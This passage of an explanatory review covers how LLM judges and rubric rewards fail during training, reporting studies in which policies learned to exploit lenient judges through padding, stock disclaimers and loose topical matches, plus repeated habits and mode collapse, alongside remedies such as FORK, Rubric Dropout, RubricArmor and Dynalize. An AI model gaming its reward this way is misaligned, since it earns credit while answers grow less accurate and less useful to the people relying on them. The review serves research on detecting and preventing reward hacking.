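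To find such errors, Li and colleagues had o4-mini search for one category at a time, compare suspicious passages in pairs and quote its evidence. In 200 stories with 1,000 planted errors, this checker found 550, and 88% of its reports were correct. Two professional writers found only 171. But they reviewed all 200 stories in two days for a dollar per story, so their result is weak evidence of what a careful reader would find.

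In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, Wan and Chen (2026) inserted pairs of plainly contradictory statements into stories of up to 100,000 words, sometimes at opposite ends of a story. They instructed a judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to look for contradictions. It reported 119 of the 120 contradictions in the right category, and the distance between the statements made no difference. An earlier, weaker judge had found 93% in stories of up to 20,000 words but only 53% in stories of 50,000 words or more.

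The new judge also raised many false alarms. Wan and Chen inserted 24 pairs of statements that agreed with each other, and the judge flagged 25% of them as the type of contradiction being tested. It flagged 79% as some type of error, mostly because the insertions disrupted the style. The real contradictions were explicit and conspicuous, so the near-perfect result doesn't show that the judge would catch subtle ones.

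Finding one conspicuous contradiction is also easier than listing them all. When a judge read whole stories and listed every contradiction, the number it reported per 10,000 words fell by about 40% from 20,000-word to 50,000-word stories, and by about another 40% from 50,000-word to 100,000-word stories, so stories five times as long produced only 1.8 times as many reports. Wan and Chen concluded that the judge was leaving contradictions out. In their main experiments, they gave it the whole story but had it report only contradictions that surface in roughly the last 10,000 words.

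The count also depends heavily on the judge. Li and colleagues' checker reported 0.11 errors per 10,000 words in stories by GPT-5. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judging a modified version of the same test, reported 5.4 in stories by the newer GPT-5.6 Luna. A newer model is unlikely to contradict itself nearly 50 times as often, so probably the first judge missed many errors, the second raised many false alarms, or both.

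Wan and Chen also had DeepSeek-V4-Pro rate the writing quality of the same stories from 1 to 10. The table shows its ratings for stories of about 10,000 words that DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote in three ways.

| How the model wrote the story | Reported contradictions per 10,000 words | Quality rating |
|---|---|---|
| In one pass | 9.3 | 8.71 |
| By chapter, with a running summary | 9.2 | 8.95 |
| By chapter, with a structured record of characters and events | 6.4 | 9.00 |

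The structured record reduced contradictions by 30% compared with the running summary, but the quality rating rose by only 0.05. Writing in chapters with a summary, instead of in one pass, left contradictions almost unchanged but raised the rating by 0.24. The stories are not matched pairs and differ in other ways, so these figures don't isolate the effect of contradictions. They suggest that a judge can list contradictions when asked to but gives them very little weight in its overall score, which training usually relies on.

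### Direct questions and reasoning

Asking a judge to find contradictions and quote the evidence reveals many problems that an overall rating misses, but only if the judge is strong enough. When De Langis and colleagues asked about coherence, most of their models still failed to separate the stories. The wording of the request also matters. In *JudgeSense* (2026), rewording a judge's prompt lowered its agreement with itself by 0.18 for coherence, the largest drop among four tasks, and by 0.03 for relevance. Both figures are adjusted for disagreement between identical runs.

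Reasoning helps most when the text states the conflicting facts openly and close together. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) tested models on short lists of spatial relations that could not all be true. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering, recognised the contradiction in 15% of cases. Of the reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 recognised it in 58% and o4-mini in 99%.

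Reasoning gives mixed results on stories. Qwen3 8B, a reasoning model, separated the paired stories better than the much larger Qwen2.5 72B, but the reasoning version of Llama 8B did no better than the ordinary one. On the shorter plot-hole test, extended reasoning raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy from 66% to 73%, while o1 scored 71% at low effort and 69% at high effort. On the longer stories, o3-mini fell from 56% at medium effort to 45% at high. Ahuja and colleagues noticed that reasoning models often adopted a mistaken hypothesis and kept building on it.

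The parts of a report can also fit together badly without contradicting each other. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' rankings of scientific surveys, which averaged almost 29,000 tokens, with human rankings of the surveys' structure. Qwen3-32B agreed with people on 57% of pairs without reasoning and 39% with it. A rubric raised GPT-5.2's agreement from 42% to 72% but lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 71% to 63%. Adding reference material to the rubric reduced GPT-5.2's agreement to 15%. The paper counts a judge's tie as wrong unless people also saw a tie, which may explain some of the figures far below 50%.

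## Checklists that credit mention over substance

A judge giving an overall verdict must decide for itself what to look for, and it often overlooks omissions. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), three Claude models judged reports, some of which lacked a finding they should have contained. In free-form verdicts, Sonnet passed every report with a missing finding and Opus passed 75% of them. With six hand-written checks, the judges caught every flaw and still passed at least 95.8% of the sound reports. With an automatically generated list, they passed at most 4.2% of the sound reports, so the results depend heavily on which checks the list contains.

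The first result shows why developers wanted rubrics as a training reward. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists advantages of rubrics over a single opaque score, including that people can see which criteria an answer met and developers can choose which qualities to reward. Training puts both advantages at risk. A judge may credit a criterion because a long answer mentions its subject, and an answer can meet more criteria while getting worse in ways no criterion covers.

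### From verdicts to a reward

In the formula that Mahmoud and colleagues use, w_k is the weight of criterion k, negative if the criterion names a fault, and g_k is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not:

R = (sum of w_k × g_k over positive weights + sum of |w_k| × (1 − g_k) over negative weights) / (sum of all |w_k|)

Suppose a town asks whether to replace its diesel buses with electric ones. A plain answer recommends the purchase, gives a reason and compares the costs. A longer answer stresses that lifetime costs matter, describes how cold weather shortens range and lists the benefits of electric buses, but never compares the costs or makes a recommendation. It also contains a false statement. The table shows the points each answer earns.

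| Criterion | Weight | Plain answer | Long answer, strict judge | Long answer, lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a choice and gives the reason | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Compares lifetime costs with diesel | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Mentions range in cold weather | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Contains a false statement | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward | | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The lenient judge counts the list of benefits as a recommendation and the remark about costs as a comparison. In a GRPO group with only these two rollouts, the plain answer scores 0.3 above the average under the strict judge and 0.05 below it under the lenient one. Dividing by the standard deviation of the two scores gives the plain answer an advantage of +1 under the strict judge and −1 under the lenient one, so the lenient judge would push the policy towards the worse answer as strongly as the strict judge pushes it towards the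 better one. The false statement lowers the score by 0.1, and because the verdict is yes or no, more false statements would not lower it further.

### How much of the new credit is false

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much of a rising score comes from lenient verdicts. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions from RubricHub, a public collection of machine-written rubrics. For each subject, they used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in one run and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in another. Every 25 steps, the panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the training judge's verdicts on 300 test prompts.

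The exploitation rate covers only criteria that the training judge credits now but didn't credit at the previous check. It is the share of their weight that belongs to criteria all three panel members reject:

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

Suppose the judge newly credits four criteria with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and all three panel members reject the second and third. The rate is (3 + 2) / 10, or 50%. If one panel member accepted the second criterion, it would no longer count, and the rate would fall to 20%. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore regard their figures as lower bounds.

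With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters trained on the medical questions with GPT-4o-mini.

The starting figure of 39% is mostly the judge's ordinary error. On the untrained model's medical answers, 10.3% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts were false credits. The panel found that those answers met only about a quarter of the rubric, so roughly a third of the credits were false before training began. The rise to 65% is better evidence of hacking, though it could have happened because the judge granted more false credits or because the policy ran out of genuine ones to earn. The panel's score leveled off,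 so the second cause probably contributed.

A conventional accuracy test would have revealed little of this problem. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with medical and science experts on answers that no one had optimised against a rubric. GPT-4o-mini scored only about three to seven points below the panel members on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for passes and fails, and GPT-OSS-120B did about as well as the panel. Wang, Hao and colleagues knew in advance which credit was false because they had planted the bias in the judge themselves, but Mahmoud and colleagues relied on the panel to decide. The panel shares some of the experts' disagreements and presumably misses some of the same errors as the training judge.

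### Three ways to credit a missing point

One RubricHub criterion asks for the statement that plasma volume grows more than red-cell mass in pregnancy and so dilutes the blood. The main types of false credit that Mahmoud and colleagues found would look like this:

- **A partly met compound criterion (36.0% of cases).** The answer states that plasma grows more than red-cell mass, but leaves out the dilution.
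- **Unstated content taken as stated (34.6%).** The answer mentions that haemoglobin readings often fall in pregnancy, and the judge supplies the explanation itself.
- **Loose topical matching (29.4%).** The answer notes that pregnancy brings large changes in blood volume, which is the right subject but a different claim.

The judge's instructions already required it to credit a criterion only if every part was met. GPT-4o-mini granted about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of false-credit types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. A language model described each of the 53,447 cases in a sentence and a smaller model sorted the sentences, so the percentages depend partly on how these models described and sorted the cases.

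*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a case of the second type. A patient asked how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent and whether the schedule varied by region. One criterion required the model to ask where the patient lived. The model gave no schedule and only remarked that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge credited it with asking.

### Does the verdict depend on the answer?

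Fan and Yoon then tested whether judges still give credit after the content that earned it is removed. They took 1,000 rollouts that a judge had credited and had GPT-5.5 delete whatever each criterion required while leaving general remarks in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. In a control, GPT-5.5 deleted general remarks and kept the required content. GPT-4o-mini then kept 93.1% of the credits, and GPT-5.4-mini kept 95.0%. Some of the original rollouts may never have contained the required content, leaving nothing to delete, but the judge was also wrong to credit those.

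Their fix has the judge give three scores for each criterion, based on whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. The criterion earns the lowest of the three. With this and several other changes to the training, accuracy on a set of medical research questions was 6.0 to 20.4 points higher than with an ordinary rubric judge. The published comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the three scores.

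In a stricter test, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2026) picked one criterion from each of 500 HealthBench conversations and had Mistral-7B write one answer that met it and one that violated it. A small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, passed the good answer and failed the bad one in 37.7% of the 493 usable pairs. Independent coin tosses would do so in 25%.

They also kept the answer and reversed the criterion, so the verdict should have flipped. The judge changed its verdict for only 16.8% of answers by Gemma and 32.2% of answers by Llama. A classifier given only the criteria could predict the judge's verdicts better than chance. This is partly to be expected, since most answers will fail a hard criterion. But difficulty can't explain the results of the first test, because both answers in a pair were judged against the same criterion.

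However, Mistral-7B is also a small model, and some of its "violations" may have met the criterion. Bagaria and colleagues describe their check of the pairs only as qualitative. Their result is good evidence against using this judge without such a test, but weak evidence about larger judges.

None of these experiments used very long texts. Mahmoud and colleagues capped answers at 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 words. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compares judges' verdicts on single criteria with human labels for research answers that average 7,100 tokens. In answers of that length, a judge has far more text in which to find something that resembles the required point.

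### What the rubric leaves out

A more accurate judge doesn't help with flaws that no criterion covers. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B and had the panel compare its answers with the untrained model's. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same three judges preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7, were:

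| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual accuracy | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues link this to what the rubrics contain. They sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts into presence criteria, which credit an answer for containing something, and absence criteria, which credit it for avoiding errors or other faults. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%. It is much easier to list the facts an answer should include than to list every way it might mislead or ramble.

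During training, the share of presence criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. After weighting, the first change added about 13.4 points to a reward out of 100, and the second subtracted less than 0.2. Criteria for safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, gained the most, rising from 25.6% to 60.4%. A model can meet these with one stock sentence. Criteria that required a specific factual statement, which the model has to know, gained only 12.5 percentage points, although they carried about half the weight.

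The judges' instructions may exaggerate the reversal. Judges without a rubric were instructed to pay special attention to false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. The accuracy scale is also based on the number of errors, so an answer with one or two gets a 5 and an answer with five or more gets a 1. A policy that writes three times as much with the same error rate will therefore lose points for accuracy.

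### More claims, more false claims

During training, the medical policy's answers grew from an average of 2,086 characters (about 350 words) to 5,778 (about 950 words). They contained more factual claims and also more false ones. Answers to hard prompts meet fewer criteria and contain more errors, which would hide any link between meeting criteria and making errors, so Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt at eight points in training. Answers that met more presence criteria tended to make more claims (correlation +0.44) and more false claims (+0.20), but the share of claims that were false stayed about the same (−0.01).

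If an answer grows from 20 claims with two errors to 50 claims with five, 90% of its claims are still true, but three more errors can mislead the reader. The rubric reward rises if the 30 added claims meet even one more criterion. Length was also associated with presence criteria (+0.53) but not with absence criteria, which is another form of the usual length bias.

The evidence on cause is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge, because they trained one policy per setting and never varied the balance between presence and absence criteria. There is a hint in the HealthBench results, where absence criteria have 22.5% of the weight. The same policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points on HealthBench prompts, compared with 1.02 on RubricHub, but its answers to the HealthBench prompts also grew much less.

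### Testing the explanation

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) did vary the balance in *Eat Your Precision*. Using the same starting model and medical rubrics, they found an even sharper reversal. GPT-5.4, judging without a rubric, preferred the trained policy to the untrained one in only 3.1% of comparisons. Increasing the weights of absence criteria raised this to 8.5%. Instead adding two general criteria, that every part of the answer be necessary and every claim correct, raised it to 4.3%. The imbalance in weight therefore explains at most a small part of the reversal. A yes-or-no criterion for padding may be too blunt, because once an answer has failed it, more padding doesn't lower the score further.

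Ryu and colleagues' own reward, FORK, checks every sentence. The ordinary rubric score serves as recall, the share of the required content that is there. Precision is the share of sentences that are both true and necessary. Each criterion has one credit to divide among the sentences that address it, so five sentences that make the same point get 0.2 each, and a judge sets the credit a sentence needs to count as necessary. In its simplest form the reward is

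F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An answer with recall of 0.8 and 10 useful sentences out of 20 scores 0.62. Adding 20 useless sentences would lower its precision to 0.25 and its score to 0.38, while the ordinary reward would remain 0.8. In the medical experiment, FORK's policy won 68.0% of comparisons with the untrained model. Its answers averaged 3,533 characters and met 32.5% of the rubric by weight, compared with 9,195 characters and 35.7% under the ordinary reward. The comparison used the same instructions as Mahmoud and colleagues, which favor concise answers, but FORK also won 84.8% with different instructions. FORK has a weakness in long reports because it measures necessity against the rubric, so it counts a useful warning as unnecessary if no criterion anticipates it.

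*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem more to adding up the criterion scores. In a weighted sum, several easy criteria can make up for one missed decision. In edits to an untrained model's medical answers, naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the ordinary reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. In one trained policy's answer, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters.

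The study then trained a 4-billion-parameter model with different ways of combining the verdicts. It measured "appropriateness" with physician-written criteria that were never part of the reward, such as whether a referral to emergency care is clear.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Rubric coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
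| Same criteria in groups, each all-or-nothing | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

ProRubric, the study's method, rewrites each group as one requirement and adds a condition that voids it, such as delaying urgent care. When asked about a baby with a fever, the policy trained on the weighted sum wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, while the policy trained with ProRubric wrote 5,300 and met both.

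The third and fourth rows each differ from the second in one respect, so they are better evidence of cause than the correlations. Cutting answer length by 42% hardly helped, while grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the loss. Every trained policy in the table still did much worse than the untrained model on appropriateness, so the way verdicts are combined explains only part of the damage. The harm also depends on the subject. On writing tasks, two judges without a rubric nearly always preferred the trained policy. On science tasks, one judge preferred the untrained model in 90.3% of pairs and the other in 1.2%, which is a reason to be careful with any single judge's verdict on such policies.

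### When to stop training

The exploitation rate requires three expensive judges at every check. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no judge, the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric into the policy's own prompt, have it write ten answers to each of 300 questions, and compute how probable the policy finds those answers with and without the rubric in view:

gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it)

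If the averages are −0.80 without the rubric and −0.50 with it, the gap is −0.30, and a typical token is about 26% less likely without the rubric. As the policy learns to write as though it had the rubric, the gap shrinks towards zero. When the gap stops shrinking or widens again, the policy has stopped learning what the rubric requires, even if the training judge's score is still rising.

In all four runs, the gap correlated closely with the panel's score (0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of it. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the gap levelled off or reversed in mid-training, while the judge's score kept rising almost to the end. In the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini, across the three policy sizes, stopping at the gap's peak would have given a panel score at most 0.13 points below the best, on a 100-point scale. Following the training score would have given one 0.45 to 1.81 points below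 the best, so using the gap instead would have improved the result slightly.

The gap can't be used to detect flaws that the rubric omits. With GPT-OSS-120B as judge, the gap kept improving until the end of training, but the panel judging without a rubric still preferred the untrained model.

### Rubric Dropout

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to make false credit harder to exploit. At each training step, they drop a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria, keeping at least three. They score all rollouts for a prompt on the same remaining criteria so that the rewards stay comparable. A stock phrase that satisfies one generic criterion earns credit only at the steps that keep that criterion.

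Randomly counting each criterion only half the time changes nothing on average, because it halves each criterion's effect, and GRPO cancels the halving when it divides by the spread of the group's scores. It does add noise, especially for answers that owe their lead to a single criterion. Suppose one answer leads its group by four points on one criterion, and another leads by one point on each of four criteria. If each criterion independently has a 50% chance of counting, both lead by two points on average, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition for why the method works, not as an established mechanism.

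They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the answers on other benchmarks. For the 8-billion-parameter model, Sonnet's scores were:

| | Medicine, best | Medicine, late average | Science, best | Science, late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| 50% dropout | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

The best scores with dropout and with the full rubric are close. Most of the benefit comes later, when dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. In science, the score Sonnet gave fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 under the full rubric. The share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini credited and Sonnet rejected fell from 37.3% to 29.5% in science, but only from 40.4% to 37.2% in medicine. Each setting had one training run, so the two-point gain in medicine could be chance. But the pattern recurred in most settings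 with smaller models, and the largest gains were on criteria that require analysis, such as comparing two approaches.

On these figures, stopping at the peak would work better than training to the end with dropout. But the developer would need to locate the peak, using either a costly second judge or a signal like the self-internalization gap.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria reward the same habit, independent 50% dropout removes both on only a quarter of steps. A variant that groups similar criteria and drops them together removes both on half of steps, and it did better than the basic method at every model size. Neither version can penalize padding or a false claim if no criterion does, because dropout only removes criteria.

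### Attacking the rubric before training

RubricArmor looks for omissions in rubrics before training starts. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. A rubric that checks only the capital gives this answer full marks.

The method starts with a rubric that a language model writes from the question alone. An attacker model then writes an answer meant to pass every criterion despite a serious defect. If the answer gets full marks and a separate judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer agrees that it preserves the valid criteria. The loop stops after seven rounds, or sooner if three in a row produce no accepted revision.

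Across nine sets of labelled answer pairs, the resulting rubrics scored the better answer higher in 77.1% of cases, compared with 70.1% for the original rubrics and 74.0% for the best rival method. The bad answers seem to be essential, since accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing an answer. The number of criteria barely grew, from 4.4 to 4.7 on one benchmark, so the gain came from better criteria rather than longer lists.

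Yang, Zhang and colleagues also trained three policies with rubrics from each method, and RubricArmor's did best on 13 of 15 measures. These included every measure that corrects for length or formatting, which suggests that the lead didn't come from padding. The study didn't count false credits or false claims during training, so this is indirect evidence about reward hacking. The questions were also ordinary chat requests, while a report of several thousand words can go wrong in many more ways, and the attacker has to produce a defect before the rubric can cover it.

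*ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests machine-written rubrics on questions that the supplied evidence can't answer, so an honest answer has to say that it can't. On 45 cases selected for difficulty, adversarial answers exploited even the most robust generator's rubrics 36% of the time, but never exploited rubrics that followed a list of permitted and prohibited claims. The measured rate also depends heavily on how researchers verify the exploits. One generator's rate was 33.3%, 75.6% and 66.7% under three configurations of the checker, with the same rubrics, answers and scores each time.

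## Habits that show only across many outputs

A counsellor can reasonably begin one reply with "Okay", but soon sounds like a machine if most replies begin that way. A scorer that reads each reply separately can't detect this habit, because the same reply could come from a counsellor who rarely begins with "Okay". Stock phrases, templates and favourite themes cause the same problem. Reading a text more closely can expose repetition within it, but not how often something happens across texts.

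*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes the extreme case, mode collapse, in which a policy produces only a narrow range of outputs. Scores for individual outputs stay high throughout, because each output is good by the measures used.

### How a slight preference takes over

As with structured answers, optimisation can turn a slight preference into a constant habit. If a reward model gives stories set in space an average score of 12.1 and all other stories 12.0, a policy maximises its average score by writing only space stories. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the expected score of single outputs is enough to cause collapse onto a narrow set of outputs, even without a faulty reward.

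Developers often add a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the starting model. If the reward model scores space stories 0.1 higher than other stories, the best policy under this penalty multiplies the starting model's odds of a space story by e^(0.1/β). For a starting model that sets 10% of its stories in space, that share rises to 23% with β = 0.1 and to more than 99.9% with β = 0.01.

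GRPO compares the rollouts for a prompt only with each other, so if all 16 begin with "Okay", it does nothing to discourage the habit. Even a person who read all 16 might not notice a problem. Sixteen stories about a space station can all contain the word "galactic" for a good reason. The word suggests a habit only if it also appears in stories about a sheep and a dentist, so someone has to compare outputs for different prompts.

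Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, reward a policy for writing varied stories, but they measure variety within one prompt. A judge classifies the genre, style and tone of each story in a group, and the reward is higher when the group spreads evenly over the categories. Another part of the reward falls when stories share names. A name that occurs in g of the G stories costs

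(g − 1) / (G − 1)

averaged over the names in the story. In a group of eight, a name costs 1 if it is in every story and nothing if it is in only one. A policy could therefore use the same heroine in one story out of eight, for every prompt, without losing any reward. The genre reward should work better against a theme like space travel, which would take up too much of each group. Their method raised measures of diversity by more than 9% on average over other approaches.

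### What the reward models encouraged

Baldo and colleagues studied such habits in their counselling and story-writing runs, where benchmark results fell while reward-model scores rose. Neither reward model was an obviously poor choice, since one had learned from clinical psychologists' preferences and the other from people's preferences between stories.

They ran versions of each policy from different points in training on held-out prompts, 1,000 conversations and 971 story ideas. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost zero to about 60%. By the end of training, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

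The habits also appeared in the reasoning that the policy wrote before its stories, even though the reward model never scored that reasoning. The share of these passages that named r/WritingPrompts, the online forum that supplied the prompts, rose from 1% to 59%. The same model writes the reasoning and the story, so an update that reinforces a story can change the reasoning too.

### Dynalize, step by step

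Baldo and colleagues published their remedy, Dynalize, in October 2026. It keeps the reward model and adds penalties that change during training:

1. Every five training steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 rollouts from the previous batch, two from each of 16 prompts. It also sees their scores, whether each score was above or below its group's average, and the penalties already in force.
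2. It looks for faults in the rollouts that scored above average, because training already discourages the others. It can add at most one penalty at a time, and only for a fault that it finds under at least two prompts.
3. A second check discards the new penalty if an existing one covers the same behaviour, so that the policy doesn't lose points twice for one fault.
4. A smaller model acts as judge and checks every new rollout against all the active penalties in a single pass.
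5. A penalty lapses when none of the sampled rollouts triggers it any longer.

The reward for an answer y to a prompt x becomes

r(x, y) = r_RM(x, y) − λ × (h_1 + h_2 + … + h_n)

where r_RM is the reward model's score, h_j is 1 if the judge finds the fault that penalty j describes and 0 if not, and λ is 0.5. Suppose one reply scores 1.3 but triggers two penalties, and a plainer one scores 0.9 and triggers none. Their rewards are then 0.3 and 0.9. In a group of just these two, the first reply's advantage changes from +0.2 to −0.3, and training now discourages it.

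A sample of 32 is small, but most habits don't stay rare for long. If 5% of all rollouts share a habit, it appears under at least two of the 16 prompts in about 47% of samples. At 20%, it does so in 99% of samples. (This assumes that the habit is equally likely under every prompt, and the model still has to notice it.)

Finding the habit early matters because the penalty also works by comparing rollouts within a group. If all 16 rollouts have the habit, they all lose 0.5 and their advantages stay the same. This happens in about 0.03% of groups when 60% of rollouts have the habit, but in 85% of groups when 99% do, and the penalty then has almost no effect.

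The judge sees only one reply and the conversation before it, so GLM 5.2 has to write penalties that apply to a single reply. It can't write that too many replies begin with "Okay". In the counselling run, it wrote a penalty for opening with casual filler, with "Okay, so" as one example. Until a penalty covered it explicitly, "Okay" had been spreading as it did in the ordinary run. None of the 15 penalties for stories mentions "galactic". The closest one is against raising the stakes to cosmic extremes.

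Dynalize finds habits by comparing outputs across prompts, then penalises each text that shows one. This is simple to enforce, but the policy loses points even for an "Okay" that no reader would mind. A fixed penalty also pushes a habit towards zero instead of towards the rate at which a good counsellor would use it. In the counselling run, the most common habits persisted at low rates, while several rarer ones disappeared within a few steps.

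### What the policies gained

The benchmark results were:

| Training | Counselling, best | Counselling, final | Stories, best | Stories, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Stopping the ordinary runs at their best point would avoid most of their decline, so the fairer comparison is between the best scores, where Dynalize leads by 0.23 and 3.2 points. Late in training, the reward models gave Dynalize's policies lower scores than the ordinary runs' policies, 0.92 against 1.00 for counselling and 10.93 against 12.19 for stories.

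The counselling benchmark, MindEval, rates ten-turn conversations with a simulated patient on five qualities, including whether the replies sound natural and avoid repeated phrases and templates. In the ordinary run, the rating for this quality fell from 3.29 at the policy's best point to an average of 2.52 late in training, which accounts for half of the fall in the overall score. Because the judge rated conversations with several replies, it could detect the repetition of "Okay" from turn to turn.

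The story benchmark scores each story separately, so its judge could not detect that nearly all the stories shared a word. The drop in scores must come from faults visible in single stories, perhaps the padding and garbled text described in some of the penalties. The benchmark may understate how much worse the collection had become.

Both benchmarks also rely on GLM 5.2 as the judge. The same model played the patients and had written the penalties, so a policy could have scored higher by learning its preferences. Baldo and colleagues had two other models rate the counselling conversations again, and Dynalize's lead late in training was 0.46 and 0.64 points, compared with 0.45 when GLM 5.2 was the judge. The counselling result therefore doesn't depend on one judge's preferences, but AI judges can miss the same flaws, and no second model judged the stories.

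On unseen conversations, more than 90% of the ordinary policy's replies triggered at least one of the 20 counselling penalties, and the average reply triggered more than four. The Dynalize policy averaged fewer than two per reply. The same judge had applied the penalties in training, so this comparison is partly a check that the training did what it was meant to do.

### Longer conversations did not prevent it

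In the counselling runs described so far, the policy wrote only one reply to a conversation from the dataset, so the reward model's input never included two of the policy's replies. Baldo and colleagues tested whether the reward model would penalise the habits if its input included several. They let the policy write up to four replies per conversation, with another language model playing the patient. The reward model scored each reply using the conversation up to that point, and the average score became the reward for the whole conversation.

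The result was much the same. MindEval scores rose and then fell while the reward model's scores kept climbing. With Dynalize, MindEval scores stayed high. Several of the 13 penalties from this run matched earlier ones, including those for asking several questions at once and for offering the patient a choice between two interpretations.

A reward model will penalize a repeated opening only if it learned to from its training pairs, and it may not have learned this from pairs of single replies. Some habits don't repeat within a conversation at all. One of the new penalties was for a stock closing question about whether there was anything else to discuss. A policy can produce this question once in every conversation, so no single conversation will show a pattern.

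### Retraining the reward model

Dynalize also produces a list of the reward model's weaknesses, with examples. To retrain the reward model on these weaknesses, Baldo and colleagues used the counselling rollouts to build about 15,000 new pairs of replies to the same prompt. The chosen reply in each pair triggered no penalty and scored in the top quarter under the original reward model, while the rejected reply triggered at least one penalty. They added these pairs to the roughly 30,000 original ones.

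Retraining raised the reward model's accuracy on test pairs from 78.48% to 78.61%. When a policy was trained on it, the MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. With the new reward model, Dynalize still outperformed ordinary training, and it found 15 penalties in that run.

Baldo and colleagues describe these penalties as mostly different from the first list, and some clearly are, such as the one against replies like "Night." and "Talk soon.", which close a conversation without warmth. Many of the original penalties concerned excess length, so the new pairs may have taught the reward model to favour replies that are too short. But the penalty "Stacked multi-part questions" returned under the same name, and about half of the 15 resemble older penalties, such as those against restating the patient's words before asking a question. Retraining seems to have created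 new weaknesses without fully removing the old ones.

The way they chose the pairs may have contributed. Every chosen reply had to score well with the original reward model, so the pairs could also have reinforced that model's other preferences. They retrained the reward model only once, and the policy then trained for 200 steps, during which it could learn to exploit the remaining flaws.

Retraining has worked better elsewhere. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to write answers that one reward model scored highly and another scored very low. They retrained the reward model with about 1,000 of these as rejected answers, then attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded. Policies trained on the resulting reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained on ordinary reward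 models.

Their reward model's score on RewardBench barely changed, from 83.29 to 83.99, so the unchanged test accuracy in the counselling experiment is weak evidence that retraining failed. The renewed fall in MindEval scores is much stronger evidence. The two studies also dealt with different faults. The attacks found answers that repeated the prompt, lacked punctuation or had gibberish in the middle, all visible in a single answer. A pair with such an answer on the rejected side clearly shows the reward model what to penalise. It is harder to write a pair that teaches it to accept "Okay" sometimes but not usually.

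### Goblins in ChatGPT

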